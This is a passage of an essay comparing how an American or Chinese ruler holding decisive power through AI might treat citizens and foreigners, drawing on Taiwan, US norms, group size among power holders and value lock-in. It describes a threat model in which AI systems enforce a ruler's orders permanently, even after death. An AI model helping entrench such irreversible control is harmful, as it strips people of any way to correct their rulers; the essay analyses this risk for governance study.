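Suppose the ruler is neither cruel nor fanatical, and divides 40 percent of the income from AI equally among citizens. Everyone has a good house, excellent doctors and plenty of free time. She lets people hold rallies calling for 60 percent because the rallies can't hurt her. She reads about them, disagrees, and keeps paying 40 percent.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies already live under a milder version of this arrangement, with generous benefits and little political power. Many people would prefer it to being poor in a democracy. But citizens also care about things other than money, such as whether AI should teach their children or whether a city should keep its old neighbourhoods. On such matters, even an unselfish ruler might refuse them because she sincerely thought she knew better. And if she grew bored or bitter, or was succeeded by someone crueller,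 nobody could force the payments to continue.

She might not tolerate the rallies. She might want people's admiration even when she didn't need their support, and insults can hurt even someone who is safe. Mao and Stalin both built personality cults while they were the most powerful men in their countries.

A ruler who felt generous towards "the people" would also have to decide which people to help. If she set aside $34 trillion a year, she could give $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, $24,000 to each of China's 1.4 billion people, or a little over $4,000 to every person on Earth.

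The United States accepts foreigners as citizens far more readily than China does. It naturalises more than 800,000 people in a typical recent year, while China's 2010 census counted only 1,448 naturalised citizens in total. An American ruler would therefore be more used to foreigners becoming American. She still might not think that foreigners who stay abroad deserve anything. American officials credit the AIDS programme the country began in 2003 with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. But in 2025 the Trump administration closed the main American aid agency, which had delivered much of that help.

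A generous ruler could also harm a people without impoverishing any of its members. She could pay every Tibetan and Uyghur the full income but have all their children taught only in Mandarin, and after a few generations their languages might survive only in archives. If she chose who could settle other planets, a group that is now a small part of humanity could eventually outnumber everyone else. Most of the people affected by these choices may not have been born yet, so they can't object.

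### What might still differ between the two countries

Elections and courts couldn't stop a ruler whose AI gave her decisive power, but she might still keep the habits and beliefs of the place where she grew up.

An American president has spent a lifetime hearing that presidents obey judges and leave office when they lose. George Washington gave up command of the army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, when he could probably have kept both for longer. But other people have usually had to enforce these norms. Richard Nixon handed over his secret tapes in 1974 after the Supreme Court ordered him to, while Congress was preparing to remove him. Donald Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, and state officials, judges and his own vice president refused to help. The habit of obeying the law was widespread in the American government, but presidents didn't reliably share it, and AI could replace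 many of the officials who did.

Openness to moral change may be a more lasting American advantage. In a country where people can argue freely, a small group with an unpopular idea, such as ending slavery or letting women vote, can eventually persuade others. A ruler from such a country might remember that her grandparents were wrong about important things and accept that she might be too. Chinese leaders have also changed their minds about important matters, including markets and the one-child policy, but the party decides which ideas people may discuss.

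Taiwan helps show whether this difference comes from culture or institutions. It shares much of mainland China's language, religion and family traditions. It was a one-party dictatorship under martial law until 1987, held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. So Chinese culture doesn't prevent democracy or moral change. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan also had fifty years of Japanese rule and decades of American protection.

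Most Taiwanese voters did not ask for same-sex marriage either. Taiwan's constitutional court ordered it in 2017, and in a referendum the following year about 72 percent voted to keep the civil code's definition of marriage as between a man and a woman. The legislature passed a separate law to satisfy the court. If this was moral progress, it came from judges who could overrule the majority.

Taiwan's example weakens the argument that "Chinese values" would make a Chinese-led future worse, but it also weakens part of the argument for an American lead. If Taiwan is freer than the mainland because of its courts and elections, Americans may be freer for the same reason. In that case, most of what makes the United States different would no longer constrain a ruler who had escaped its courts and elections.

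The case for China rests largely on equality. Its ruling party teaches that a country's wealth should benefit everyone, and it has often restrained billionaires, while many American politicians regard large payments to people who don't work as morally wrong. Xi Jinping has said much the same about welfare, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. Even so, a party leader who announced an equal income for all could present it as fulfilling communism. If party leaders sincerely want a good life for ordinary people and their failures have come mostly from ignorance, better advice from AI would help them a lot. A cynic would say they use the ideology to gain power and would drop it once they no longer needed it.

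People in other countries might have a further reason to prefer a Chinese ruler. China hasn't fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States has fought several, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But for most of that time China has had much less military power than the United States, so its restraint may not last. Both governments are strongly nationalist. Xi promises the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which includes taking control of Taiwan, and Trump promises to put America first.

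A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that if the United States won the race to superintelligence, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a chief executive or a board would govern the AI. On this view, the choice is between an American and a Chinese oligarchy or dictatorship. This is a strong argument about institutions but a weaker one about rulers' values, since an American oligarch and a Chinese one might still want different things. Both institutions and values are also hard to predict. Few people in 1750 would have guessed that industry would lead to state pensions and votes for nearly all adults.

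### How many people share the power

A ruler whom nobody contradicts is less able to notice her mistakes than a group whose members disagree. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that a lone dictator might be surrounded by yes-men who depend on her completely. It also argues that most of the gain from honest criticism would probably come from going from one person in power to between ten and a hundred, though they would have to talk to one another and not just to their own flatterers.

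A larger group can also agree to fund causes that its members wouldn't fund alone or in a small group. Suppose each person in power has a favourite project, such as monuments to his family, but also cares a little about ending disease abroad. He values a dollar spent on disease at only 1 percent of a dollar spent on monuments, so on his own he builds monuments. If seven people, as many as sit on China's Politburo Standing Committee, agree to give a dollar each, each gets what he regards as 7 cents' worth of good for his dollar, so he still prefers monuments. If 535 people, as many as sit in the US Congress, make the same agreement, each gets $5.35 worth, and all of them should accept. This difference could matter, but only if Congress actually shared control of the AI.

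Larger groups are also more likely to include someone with unusually good values. If one person in 10,000 is both strongly committed to doing what is right and correct about what that is, a group of seven has about a 0.07 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance. She could do a great deal of good if the others cared mainly about their own comfort and sold her the resources they didn't want, such as distant planets. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything, but Forethought thinks one person probably couldn't do that alone. From this narrow perspective, its best guess for the ideal number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million.

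That range depends on guesses about how common very good and very bad people are, and Forethought's guesses for very good people run from one in four to one in a million. In the model, the people in power also differ from one another as much as people picked at random from all of humanity. Seven men who rose through the same party are much more alike than that, and so are the executives of an AI company. The comparison favours the United States if Congress, the courts, the states and several companies all keep some control, but not if one president or chief executive takes all of it. China would also gain from a larger group if the party's Central Committee or the national legislature had real power over AI.

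### When values become permanent

In past dictatorships, the dictator's death gave citizens some relief. Less than a month after Mao died in September 1976, his successors arrested four of his closest allies, including his widow, and within a few years Deng had reversed much of what Mao stood for. An AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death, or perhaps help the ruler live much longer. Either could help bring about lock-in, a state in which a choice of values or rulers can no longer be reversed. Althaus and Baumann fear above all that a sadistic ruler might achieve lock-in, because nobody would be left to stop them.

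Lock-in could come months or years after someone first commands decisive AI, because the ruler might still need to replace human soldiers and officials. An elected ruler might have to face voters during that time, and one who expected to lose would have a reason to hurry. The US Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, and voters are due to choose his successor in November 2028. If AI became decisive in the middle of that year and replacing the army took two more years, the election would help determine who was in charge when the change became irreversible. If AI instead became decisive in February 2029, a new president would have nearly four years before the next presidential election.

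Chinese citizens have no vote at the party congress due in 2027. American voters don't elect the chief executives of AI companies either, but they could elect a Congress that takes the AI away from a company while Congress still can.

Even an election at the right moment would be a strange way to decide something permanently. Trump won in 2024 with about 77 million votes, from less than a quarter of the American population. Several million of his voters could easily have chosen differently if prices had been lower, and children and people not yet born had no vote.

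Voters' values also change. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. If an AI had locked in the majority's view in 1958, it would still be enforcing it even though nearly everyone now disagrees. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill warns that trying to lock in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors we can't yet see. He thinks a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

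A careful ruler might make a procedure permanent instead of a set of values. She could order the AI to obey whoever wins an election every four years and to refuse any order to cancel an election. Later voters could then correct her mistakes, but they could also elect someone cruel, so she might want to add a few promises that voters couldn't undo, such as an income for every citizen. That would also make her definition of a citizen permanent.
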